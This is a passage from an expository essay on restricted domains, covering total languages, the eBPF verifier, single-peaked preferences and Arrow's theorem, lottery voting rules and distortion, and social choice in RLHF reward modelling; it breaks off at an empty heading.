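A total language with basic arithmetic can't express an interpreter for itself that takes programs as ordinary data, such as numbers. Suppose every program in a language *L* takes a natural number, always halts and returns a natural number. We can encode each program's text as a number. An interpreter for *L* is a function *I*(*p*, *x*) that returns the result of running the program with code *p* on input *x*.

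Suppose *L* could express *I*. Then it could also express

*d*(*x*) = *I*(*x*, *x*) + 1,

provided that it allows a variable to appear twice and can add 1. Let *k* be the code of *d*. By the definition of *d*, *d*(*k*) = *I*(*k*, *k*) + 1. But *I*(*k*, *k*) is the result of running *d* on *k*, which is *d*(*k*). So *d*(*k*) = *d*(*k*) + 1, which is impossible for a number.

In an unrestricted language the same definition causes no contradiction, because *d*(*k*) runs forever. In a total language *d*(*k*) has to return a number, so *L* can't express *I*. Yet *I* is computable and always halts, because every program in *L* halts. Turner (2006), in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming*, gives the general argument that any list of total functions a computer can generate leaves out some total computable function. A language designer who excludes every program that runs forever must therefore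 also exclude some that halt.

The proof doesn't cover interpreters that take programs in some other form. In 2016 Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg built a self-interpreter for a total language called System F-omega, using an encoding that preserves the types of programs. Under that encoding, applying the interpreter to a program and that program's own code, as *d* does, violates the type rules.

Turner thought programmers could do without self-interpreters. A total language can have an interpreter written in a stronger total language, which can in turn have one written in a still stronger language. A compiler for *L* only translates programs and doesn't run them, so the theorem doesn't rule out writing it in *L*.

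Restriction can also make programs longer. Manuel Blum proved in *On the size of machines* (1967) that for some functions the increase is larger than any computable bound fixed in advance. A version of the argument for bounded loops uses the same trick as the interpreter proof. Consider a program *P* in an unrestricted language that does the following on input *x*:

1. Compute *N* = 2^10,000.
2. Run every bounded-loop program of at most *N* characters on *x*.
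3. Return the largest result plus 1.

*P* always halts, since it runs finitely many programs that all halt. It fits easily into 10,000 characters, because an interpreter for bounded loops is short. Some bounded-loop program computes the same function, since *N* is fixed and a programmer could in principle write out all those programs in sequence and compare their results. But no bounded-loop program of at most *N* characters does, because on every input *P* returns a larger number than any such program does. The shortest bounded-loop version is therefore longer than 2^10,000 characters, a number with about 3,000 digits. Replacing 2^10,000 with a faster-growing computable function makes the gap as large as we like.

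*P* has no practical use, since it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. Blum's theorem rules out a general guarantee that programs stay reasonably short when written in a restricted language, but it doesn't show that useful programs get longer. Turner's experience suggests that most useful programs barely change.

### The eBPF verifier

Linux applies this approach to code that users load into its kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the whole machine. With eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), users can attach programs to points in the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or monitor other software. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that each program first passes through a verifier. The verifier checks that the program accesses memory safely, has bounded control flow and terminates on every input, according to *Keel* (Cai, Chang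 and Nagarakatte, 2026).

The verifier is an abstract interpreter. It follows the paths through a program and, as the Linux kernel documentation describes, tracks the range of possible values in each register and stack slot. It represents these values with intervals and a domain that records each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. If the verifier can't prove that an operation is safe, the kernel doesn't load the program.

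In Linux 4.14, which Oracle's *Notes on BPF (5)* describes, a BPF program could have at most 4,096 instructions and no loops, so programmers had the compiler write out each pass of a short loop separately. In 2019 Linux 5.2 let the verifier process up to a million instructions for privileged users, and Linux 5.3 began to accept loops that the verifier can follow to their end within that limit. The verifier avoids the halting problem because it only has to determine whether its own check succeeds within a fixed number of steps.

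The verifier still rejects some correct programs. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte *u* and has at most 800 − *u* bytes, so it always ends by byte 800. But the verifier stores the starting point and the length as separate intervals, both [0, 800]. It adds them, gets [0, 1600], and rejects the program. An interval analyser loses the same kind of information when it doesn't reduce *x* − *x* to 0.

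A programmer then has to find a version that the verifier accepts. The error message may not help much, because it marks where verification stopped. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) points out that this point can be far from where the program lost the required proof. The compiler can also cause a rejection by making a small change that doesn't affect the program's behaviour.

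Bugs in the verifier have caused further rejections. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) studies a family of bugs that had affected Linux for over three years. Suppose the bit record shows that a register holds exactly 15, while its interval is still [0, 15]. At a branch that requires the register to be at most 10, an older version of the verifier cut the interval to [0, 10]. It then used the bit record to raise the lower bound to 15, which gave the impossible interval [15, 10]. This proves that the program can never take the branch, but the verifier reset the interval to all possible values and continued. It could therefore reject the program for an error in code that never runs.

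In one incident, the verifier rejected valid programs from Cilium, a widely used networking tool, after a machine rebooted, and an entire cluster lost its connections. Vishwanathan and colleagues devised a quick test for such contradictions, which lets the verifier skip branches that can never run. The test adds about 1.5% to the verifier's running time on average, and Linux has adopted the test's central operation.

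Other bugs have let unsafe programs through. In 2020 Manfred Paul used an error in the verifier's bounds for 32-bit operations to gain full control of a Linux machine at the Pwn2Own hacking contest. Researchers have since used a tool called Agni to prove that the verifier's arithmetic and jump operations are sound, and Vishwanathan and colleagues say the tool covers versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1. That proof didn't rule out the false rejections, because it covers only branches that a program can actually take.

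The kernel can accept more programs if users supply the missing proof. In BCF, the kernel writes a formula for the case where the program reaches the operation and the safety check fails. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that the formula can't be true, and the kernel only has to check that proof. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof takes 33 steps. Cai and colleagues report that BCF and a similar project let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs it had rejected. But they found 13 bugs in BCF's proof checker and showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program past it. They wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved its soundness in the proof assistant Lean.

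A program that the eBPF verifier accepts can still do the wrong thing. *Heimdall* (2026), which presents a tool for translating eBPF programs into Rust, describes nine kinds of bug in such programs. For example, a program may call a kernel function to fill a buffer, ignore a result showing that the call failed, and use the buffer's contents anyway. The verifier checks that the program may access the buffer but doesn't check whether the contents are valid. The tool found and fixed 137 such unchecked results in 115 programs.

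Programmers do extra work when they write a program in a restricted language, and the guarantee then covers every run. The restriction is worthwhile only if they can still write useful programs. In eBPF they can write many, because filtering a packet or recording an event seldom needs a long computation.

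## Restricting voters' preferences: single-peaked domains and Arrow's theorem

A domain restriction in social choice is a prediction about which combinations of rankings will occur. Linux can refuse to load a program that breaks its rules, but election officials can't turn away voters whose preferences don't fit the prediction, so the voting rule still has to return a result when the prediction is wrong. The best-known restriction is Duncan Black's, which requires preferences to be single-peaked. When it holds and the number of voters is odd, majority voting on pairs of options meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

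### Where Arrow's proof needs every profile

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a short proof that any rule meeting Arrow's other conditions has a dictator. The proof follows one option, *b*, through a series of profiles.

1. Suppose every voter ranks *b* either first or last. Then society must also rank *b* first or last. Otherwise society would place some option *a* at least as high as *b*, and *b* at least as high as some option *c*. Now let every voter move *c* above *a*. This changes nobody's order of *a* and *b*, or of *b* and *c*, because *b* is at the top or bottom of every ranking. By IIA society keeps both comparisons, so by transitivity it places *a* at least as high as *c*. But every voter now prefers *c* to *a*, so by weak Pareto society must too, which is a contradiction.
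2. Start with a profile in which everybody ranks *b* last, so that society does too. Then move *b* from last place to first in one voter's ranking after another. By step 1, *b* jumps from last to first in society's ranking at some voter's move. She is the pivotal voter.
3. Let the pivotal voter rank *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*. The voters before her keep *b* first, those after her keep *b* last, and all of them order *a* and *c* however they like. Society prefers *a* to *b*, because everybody orders those two as they did just before the pivotal voter's move. It prefers *b* to *c*, because everybody orders those two as they did just after it. So society prefers *a* to *c*, whatever the other voters think of *a* and *c*.

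The pivotal voter therefore decides every comparison that doesn't involve *b* and, by a short further argument, those that do. Steps 1 and 3 both require that voters be free to reorder *a* and *c* while *b* stays at the top or bottom, which a domain restriction can prevent.

### The median voter

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) defines single-peakedness for rankings without ties. With the options arranged in a line, a voter's ranking is single-peaked if she prefers *y* to *z* whenever *y* lies between her favourite and *z*. She may rank two options on opposite sides of her favourite in either order. A profile is single-peaked if every voter's ranking is single-peaked on the same line. Equivalently, for any three options on that line, no voter ranks the middle one last.

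Condorcet's profile fails this test for every line, because each of its three options comes last in somebody's ranking. Arrow's proof fails on single-peaked profiles because it needs voters to reorder *a* and *c* freely. The proof has some voters rank *b* last, and only an option at an end of the line can come last, so *b* must be an end option. A voter who ranks *b* first must then rank the others by their distance from *b*, so she can't reorder *a* and *c*. Suppose three voters use majority rule and the line runs *b*, *a*, *c*. The second voter is pivotal and prefers *a* to *c*, but the first ranks *b* first and so must also prefer *a* to *c*. Step 3 therefore shows only that society prefers *a* to *c* when two of the three voters do.

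Suppose three voters must choose a budget of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 million, and rank the levels from best to worst as follows:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 10 |
| 2 | 30, 20, 10, 40, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 |

All three rankings are single-peaked. The favourites are 20, 30 and 50, so voter 2 is the median voter. Black's median voter theorem is that, with single-peaked rankings and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a pairwise vote. To prove it, we line the voters up by their favourites and compare the median favourite with any option to its left. Everyone to the median voter's right in the line prefers the median favourite, because it is either their own favourite or lies between their favourite and the rival option. Together with the median voter, they are a majority. The same argument works for options to the right.

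The rest of the majority ranking is also free of cycles. With an odd number of voters, no pairwise vote is tied, so if majority preference were not transitive, some three options would form a cycle. Let M be the option that lies between the other two on the line, X the option that beats M, and Y the option that beats X. Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter, so some voter prefers Y to X and X to M. That voter ranks M last of the three, which single-peakedness rules out.

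In the budget example, the majority ranking is 30, 20, 40, 50, 10, which matches no voter's own ranking. Restricting voters to single-peaked preferences gives up only Arrow's unrestricted domain condition. Majority voting still satisfies IIA and weak Pareto, and the median voter is not a dictator, because a different voter may be the median when preferences change.

Now suppose that voter 3 wants either a large programme or almost nothing, and ranks the levels 50, 10, 20, 30, 40. Level 20 then beats every other level, but 10 beats 40, 40 beats 50, and 50 beats 10. One voter whose preferences aren't single-peaked is enough to create a cycle among the levels that lose to 20.

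Ties cause a smaller problem when the number of voters is even. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, two voters rank three options B, A, C and two rank them C, B, A, which is single-peaked on the line A, B, C. A ties with C, and C ties with B, but all four voters prefer B to A. Strict majority preference is still transitive, but Arrow's condition requires ties to be transitive too. Adding one fixed ranking that is single-peaked on the same line makes the total odd and removes the problem.

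With four or more options, the restriction excludes most rankings. A voter must rank one of the two end options last, then one of the two new ends next to last, and so on until a single option is left. There are two choices at each step, so only 2^(*m*−1) of the *m*! possible rankings of *m* options remain. That is 4 of 6 rankings for three options, 16 of 120 for five, and 512 of 3,628,800 (about one in 7,000) for ten.

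In 1966, Amartya Sen found a weaker sufficient condition, value restriction. It requires that, among any three options, at least one is never ranked first of the three, never ranked second or never ranked third. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any two of these majorities share a voter, so some voter ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. These rankings form Condorcet's profile, in which each option appears in every position, so value restriction prevents the cycle. Single-peakedness is the case in which nobody ranks the middle option third. The rankings A, B, C; C, A, B; and C, B, A are not single-peaked on any line, because each option comes last once. But they satisfy value restriction because nobody ranks B first, and the majority ranking is C, A, B.

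### Rules that reward honest voting

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved another impossibility theorem, about rules that pick a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. A voter can manipulate such a rule if, in some profile, submitting a false ranking gets her a winner she prefers. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is that if a rule accepts every profile, at least three options can win, and no voter can manipulate it, then the rule is a dictatorship.

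When preferences are single-peaked, voters can't manipulate a rule that chooses the median favourite. In the budget example the winner is 30, and voter 3 would like it to be higher. If she claims that her favourite is 40, the median is still 30, and if she claims 10, it falls to 20, which she likes less. By misreporting, a voter can move the median only away from her own favourite. Voters can manipulate a rule that chooses the average, however. The average of 20, 30 and 50 is about 33.3, and voter 1 could bring it down to 30 by claiming 10.

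In 1980 Hervé Moulin described all the rules of this kind for profiles that are single-peaked on a fixed line. He required that no voter can manipulate the rule, that exchanging two voters' ballots never changes the winner, and that the rule never picks an option if everybody prefers some other one. For *n* voters with favourites *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the rules that qualify are exactly those that choose

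median(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, *α*₁, …, *α*ₙ₋₁)

for some fixed options *α*₁, …, *α*ₙ₋₁. These fixed options act as the votes of *n* − 1 "phantom voters" who never change their minds.

Three real voters need two phantoms. With one phantom at each end of the line, the rule picks the ordinary median. With both at the left end, it picks the lowest favourite. If both are at 40 million, the result is 40 million unless all three real voters want less or all three want more, so 40 million works like a status quo that only unanimous voters can change. Moulin's theorem leaves a designer some choice, but every rule it allows uses only each voter's favourite and ignores the rest of the ranking. The theorem also covers only false rankings that fit the line.

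Single-peakedness can also help people who want to rig an election. For many voting rules, calculating whom to bribe or which voters to add is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every electorate. *The Shield that Never Was* (2009) shows that approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they accept, loses some of this protection when the electorate is single-peaked, because a fast algorithm can then find which voters to add or remove to make a chosen candidate win. In *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011) point out that real electorates usually contain some "mavericks" who don't fit the line. They found cases where a single maverick makes such problems NP-hard again, and many others where the fast algorithms still work with a reasonable number of mavericks.

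### Two issues at once

Suppose the three voters set two budgets together, one for schools and one for roads. Voter 1 wants 50 million for each. Voter 2 wants 60 for schools and 50 for roads, and voter 3 wants 50 and 60. Each prefers whichever proposal is closer to her ideal, measured as straight-line distance on a graph of the two budgets. On either budget alone, with the other held fixed, their preferences are single-peaked. But the following votes are possible:

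1. The current budgets are 55 for schools and 55 for roads. Voters 1 and 2 prefer 55 and 46.
2. Voters 1 and 3 prefer 46 and 46 to that.
3. Voters 2 and 3 prefer 63 and 63 to that.
4. All three voters prefer 55 and 55 to that.

The majority votes have brought the group back to its starting point, through a proposal that everybody likes less than that point. Each of the first three proposals is close to the mirror image of the policy before it across the line through two voters' ideals. It is slightly nearer to those two ideals and can be much further from the third. On an unbounded plane, similar moves can take the policy arbitrarily far from all three ideals. Once it is far enough away, all three voters prefer any given target to it, so a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other.

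Richard McKelvey proved a general version of this in 1976. If voters judge policies by their distance from an ideal in two or more dimensions, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other unless, roughly, the voters' ideals pair off in opposite directions around a central one. Such balance is very unlikely in a large electorate, so whoever sets the order of the votes could in theory obtain any result.

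Single-peakedness in several dimensions is a weak condition. Elkind and colleagues discuss a definition that uses several lines, under which an option lies between two others only if it does so on every line. They proved that every profile of up to four options meets this definition with two lines, and every profile of up to 16 options meets it with three. With three options and two lines, then, the restriction excludes no profiles, so Arrow's theorem applies in full.

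### Cycles in real elections

Cycles nevertheless seem to be rare. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) examined surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella converted these ratings into rankings and looked for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a pairwise vote.

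All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner, and so did 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011, which had a cycle at the top that disappeared when the researchers weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also resampled each survey 10,000 times, and in 198 of the parliamentary elections no resample produced a cycle at the top. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five formed a cycle.

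Single-peakedness in the strict sense can't explain these results. Barbaro and Kurella note that nearly every possible ranking occurs in a large electorate, so neither Black's condition nor Sen's is likely to hold. Voters' opinions aren't one-dimensional either. Describing the ratings required three underlying dimensions in 49% of the elections and two in another 34%.

Their explanation is that preferences follow ideology closely enough to prevent a cycle, even if not perfectly. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. But only 50 of the 938 respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, the order that would help reverse both. Fewer than 20% ranked D66, the party in the middle, last.

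These results are consistent with McKelvey's theorem, which assumes that someone can propose any point in the space. In an election, voters choose among a few parties, and nobody picked those parties' positions to produce a cycle. A legislature that can amend a bill freely is closer to McKelvey's setting, but the surveys provide no evidence about legislatures. The surveys also measure ratings rather than votes, and Barbaro and Kurella had to assume that the ratings were sincere. Other researchers have reported likely cycles in the 1994 Danish and 2016 American elections.

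Rankings from outside politics also suggest that single-peakedness is sufficient but far from necessary. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2022) gathered 7,582 sets of rankings, mostly from sports and music charts. In a Formula 1 season, for example, the drivers are the options and each race counts as a voter. Most of these "elections" had a Condorcet winner. But the only earlier measurements Boehmer and Schaar knew of, by Sui and colleagues, found that most real elections were far from single-peaked. Even when Sui and colleagues could choose two lines, they could fit only 47% to 65% of voters.

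### Nearly single-peaked electorates

Elkind and colleagues give an algorithm that determines whether any line fits a profile, in time proportional to the size of the input. If none does, *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) compares several measures of how close the profile comes. One is the number of options that must be deleted before a line fits, which a fast algorithm can find. Another measure is the largest share of voters who fit a single line.

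Majority preferences can form a cycle even when almost all voters are single-peaked on the same line. Suppose 50 voters rank three options A, B, C, another 50 rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. The first 100 voters, more than 99% of the electorate, are single-peaked on the line A, B, C. But when the last voter is included, A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50. Near single-peakedness makes cycles less likely, but it doesn't rule them out for every profile, as the theorem does when all voters are single-peaked.

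*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether discussion raises this share, using nine Deliberative Polls. In these polls, organisers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups, question experts and policy makers, and then answer the original questions again. The polls covered 13 issues with three to five options each, including electricity supply in Texas, the Australian head of state and an airport in New Haven.

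For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most participants before the weekend, and again after it. The share who fitted rose by 10 percentage points on average. The change depended on how much public attention an issue had already received:

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 48.6% | +14.1 points |
| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | +11.6 points |
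| High | 3 | 75.1% | −0.6 points |

The starting shares are hard to compare because the best line always fits at least two thirds of strict rankings with three options, but may fit only a third with four. The largest rise, from 51.5% to 80.3%, was on whether towns around New Haven should share tax revenue, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. On the Australian head of state, the share fell from 82.8% to 77.6%.

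Participants seem to have come to agree more about what they were disagreeing about, which List and colleagues call "meta-agreement". But an index of agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. List and colleagues think the meta-agreement came partly from learning. On the ten issues where they could measure knowledge, the share rose by 14.7 points among participants who knew more at the end, and by 5.2 points among the rest.

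Participants might also have changed their minds while reading at home or just by answering the questions twice. In an experiment within the New Haven poll, half of the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. On revenue sharing, the rise in each half came largely or entirely while that half was discussing the issue, which suggests that the discussion caused it.

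Even after a weekend of discussion, only about half to 70% of the participants had preferences on the Texas electricity policies that were single-peaked along one shared line. Agreeing to see an issue along one dimension is also demanding, since it leaves little room for people who judge the options by something else. All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend, so discussion never produced one where there had been none.

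## Richer ballots and lotteries as answers to Arrow's theorem

In Arrow's framework, a voting rule takes only rankings as input and returns a single ranking. Single-peakedness limits which rankings voters submit. A designer can also change the framework itself, by letting ballots record how strongly voters prefer one option to another or by having the rule return a lottery, which gives each option a probability of winning.

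### Adding up utilities

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen studied rules that use voters' utilities, which are numbers for how good each option is for each voter. The utilities are cardinal if differences between them have meaning, so that a voter can prefer A to B twice as strongly as B to C. Suppose the three voters in Condorcet's cycle have these utilities:

| Voter | A | B | C |
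|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Sum | 16 | 24 | 12 |

The rankings alone form a cycle, but the utilitarian rule, which ranks options by the sum of their utilities, puts B first, A second and C third. B ranks above A because voter 2 prefers it by ten points, while the other two voters prefer A by only one point each.

The sum works for every profile, never produces a cycle, satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator. It also satisfies a version of IIA in which society's ranking of two options depends only on the voters' utilities for those two. It violates Arrow's version, which allows that ranking to depend only on voters' rankings. If voter 2's utilities were 0, 1 and 0.5, her ranking would be the same, but A would beat B by 16 to 15.

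Sen showed that cardinal utilities don't help unless we can also compare them between people. Without such comparisons, multiplying one voter's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, must leave society's ranking unchanged. If each voter orders *x* and *y* the same way in two profiles of utilities, we can rescale and shift her utilities in the first profile until her numbers for *x* and *y* match those in the second. Society must therefore rank *x* and *y* the same way in both profiles. This means that only the voters' rankings of *x* and *y* matter, so Arrow's IIA holds again and the rule has a dictator.

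The utilitarian sum needs one unit of utility to mean the same for every voter. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins objected that no observation can establish this. If we multiply voter 3's utilities by ten, they still predict the same choices, even between gambles, but C now wins with 102 points, against 70 for A and 69 for B. Arrow agreed with Robbins, so his framework excludes comparisons of utility between people.

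Sen replied that the comparisons don't have to be exact. Few people doubt that Nero gained less from burning Rome than the other Romans lost, though nobody can measure either. Sen's method ranks one option above another only if its sum is larger under every weighting in a given range. In the example, B stays first as long as no voter's unit counts for more than three times another's. A and C can change places within that range, so the method leaves them unranked relative to each other. The method gives up Arrow's requirement that society compare every pair, and somebody still has to choose the range without a measurement to settle it.

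### Choosing by lottery

The simplest lottery rule is random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and chooses her favourite. In Condorcet's cycle, each option wins with probability 1/3.

A random dictatorship picks one voter by lottery and chooses her favourite option. A voter can't gain by misreporting her ranking, because her ballot matters only if she is picked, and then she gets her favourite. Allan Gibbard's 1977 work implies that random dictatorships are the only lottery rules that voters can't manipulate and that never choose an option when everybody prefers some other one. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) consider this result much more positive than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, since every voter can have the same chance of deciding. If voters have equal chances and the rule returns the chosen voter's whole ranking, it also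 satisfies a version of IIA, because the chance that society ranks *x* above *y* is the share of voters who do.

Random dictatorship cannot choose a compromise that is no voter's favourite. Suppose 100 voters split into groups of 34, 33 and 33 whose favourites are A, B and C, and all of them rank D second. D beats every other option head-to-head with at least 66 votes, but random dictatorship never chooses it.

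Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras considered in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in more detail in 1984, choose D with certainty. The margin of *x* over *y* is the share of voters who prefer *x* to *y* minus the share who prefer *y* to *x*. We compare two lotteries by drawing an option from each and taking the expected margin. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero, and it's enough to check this against each option. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists.

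In Condorcet's cycle every winning margin is 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of the three options.

- Against A, option B loses by 1/3 and C wins by 1/3, so (*c* − *b*)/3 must be at least 0.
- Against B, A wins and C loses, so (*a* − *c*)/3 must be at least 0.
- Against C, B wins and A loses, so (*b* − *a*)/3 must be at least 0.

Together these give *c* ≥ *b* ≥ *a* ≥ *c*, so all three probabilities are 1/3, as under random dictatorship. The two rules give different probabilities when the majorities differ in size. Suppose 30% of voters rank the options A, B, C, 45% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 10 points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 40. Random dictatorship gives the options 30%, 45% and 25%, while the maximal lottery gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Against A, for example, the maximal lottery has an average margin of zero, because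 B loses by 10 points 40% of the time and C wins by 40 points 10% of the time.

Brandl and colleagues proved that only maximal lotteries meet two consistency requirements at once. First, when two separate electorates choose the same lottery, the combined electorate must choose it too. Second, adding a variant of one option must not change the chances of the other options, and the variants must split their combined chance as they would in a vote among themselves. Under mild technical conditions, no rule without lotteries meets both requirements. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves the same result in a different formal framework.

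Voters can sometimes manipulate maximal lotteries, though not when one option beats all the others. Maximal lotteries also violate IIA. In Condorcet's cycle, A and B have equal chances of winning. If all three voters move C to last place, A is certain to win, even though nobody has changed their order of A and B.

Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that few people would accept a lottery for the American presidency, and think lotteries are better suited to frequent, small decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch. Maximal lotteries also leave fewer elections to chance than random dictatorship, which randomizes almost every time. They choose with certainty any option that beats each of the others head-to-head, so they rarely randomize if cycles are as rare as election surveys suggest.

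### Distortion

Distortion measures how much utility a rule can lose because it uses only rankings. It is the worst-case ratio of the best option's average utility to that of the option the rule chooses. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006.

Suppose each voter's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. There are ten options, and nine equally large groups of voters each have a different favourite. All of them rank the tenth option, a compromise, second. If the rule chooses the compromise, the voters may have utility 1 for their favourites and 0 for everything else, so the ratio of the best option's average utility to the chosen option's is infinite. If it chooses one group's favourite, that group may have utility 1/10 for every option, while everybody else has 1/2 for their own favourite and 1/2 for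 the compromise. The chosen option then has an average utility of 1/90 and the compromise has 41/90, a ratio of 41. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must give the same result in both.

With *m* options, this ratio grows in proportion to *m*², and no rule without lotteries can do better in the worst case. Lotteries reduce the ratio, but it still grows at least as fast as √*m*.

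### Training AI systems on conflicting judgements

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. When people disagree, the reward model combines their preferences, usually without anyone having chosen a voting rule.

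In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to this process and concluded that no unique voting rule can align AI systems democratically. He illustrated the choice between rules with the 30–45–25 profile above, where plurality voting chooses B and a runoff chooses A (his text reverses the two results). He also used Sen's liberal paradox, the result that no rule can accept every profile, satisfy weak Pareto and give each of two people the final say over a private matter. He inferred from it that RLHF can't respect every user's private preferences. But the paradox arises only when people have preferences about each other's private matters. A rule can also be democratic without meeting all of Arrow's conditions on every profile.

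Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, instead concluded that a rule that uses only rankings has to weaken IIA, and that many reasonable rules remain once it does. These rules can produce different winners. In one example with 23 voters, three well-known rules produce three different ones. Developers should therefore choose a rule openly, and Mishra likewise wanted them to disclose it.

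Conitzer and colleagues suggested having a jury rank the responses and combining its rankings before fitting the reward model. Developers could instead train a model to predict each person's ratings and combine the predictions for a representative sample of people. That would use cardinal utilities, which raises the problem of comparing them between people. A language model can also give different responses to the same prompt, so its output can be a lottery over responses.

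Near-duplicate responses make the choice of voting rule matter in practice. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters may split 26% to 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins a plurality vote with 48%. Duplicates also badly affect the Borda count, which some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use, but not maximal lotteries.

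Restricting the output can create new impossibilities. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that compute a response's reward as a weighted sum of numbers describing it. They proved that the usual ways of fitting the weights can violate Pareto, meaning that of two responses, the one everybody prefers can get the lower reward.

Suppose one group scores a response at (*x*, *y*) as *x* + *y*, another scores it as −*x*, and the fitted reward is *x*. Both groups prefer a response at (−0.01, 0.02) to one at (0, 0), but the reward model scores the second higher. Its fit depends mainly on comparisons between responses that are far apart, on which the groups disagree, so misranking this close pair barely worsens the fit. Without the restriction to weighted sums, the standard method gives the Borda ranking, which satisfies Pareto.

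Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that avoids the problem. It fills the ranking one place at a time, giving priority to responses that win more majority comparisons. It puts a response in a place only if some weighted sum can produce the resulting ranking without violating Pareto. The rule works if each person's ranking comes from a weighted sum.

More flexible reward models don't solve the problem by themselves. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and some small neural networks can still violate Pareto. They showed that weighted sums do satisfy it in an idealized setting where the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the responses in each pair are equally far apart. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead adjusted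 each response's reward individually until it satisfied Pareto. Such adjustments can't carry over to responses the model hasn't seen, so they also developed a method for fitting the weights, which reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by about 16% on one set of human judgements.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average utility RLHF can lose. They assumed that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user chooses *x* over *y* with probability

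1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))).

If *β* is large, users almost always choose the response they prefer. If it is small, their choices are noisy, and how often they choose a response says something about how strongly they prefer it. This information keeps the distortion bounded, however many responses there are. With one comparison per user, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is

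(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*)),

or about 2.5 when *β* is 5. More users don't lower it. Suppose a small minority gets utility 1 from one response and nothing from the others, while everybody else gets a tiny utility from every response except that one. With the right group sizes, users split evenly on every pair. The comparisons then can't reveal which response is special, even though its average utility is higher.

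Maximal lotteries reach this bound exactly, and the corresponding AI training method is Nash learning from human feedback. RLHF can do about twice as badly when *β* is large. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original one, and under that constraint RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *β*, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same. These results still assume that utilities are comparable. Because *β* is the same for everybody, a user who chooses more consistently counts as having stronger preferences, even if she only read the responses more carefully.

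A single lottery for all users can also serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that approaches the same bound simultaneously for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. In a small experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method requires knowing which groups each user belongs to.

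### Uncertain objectives

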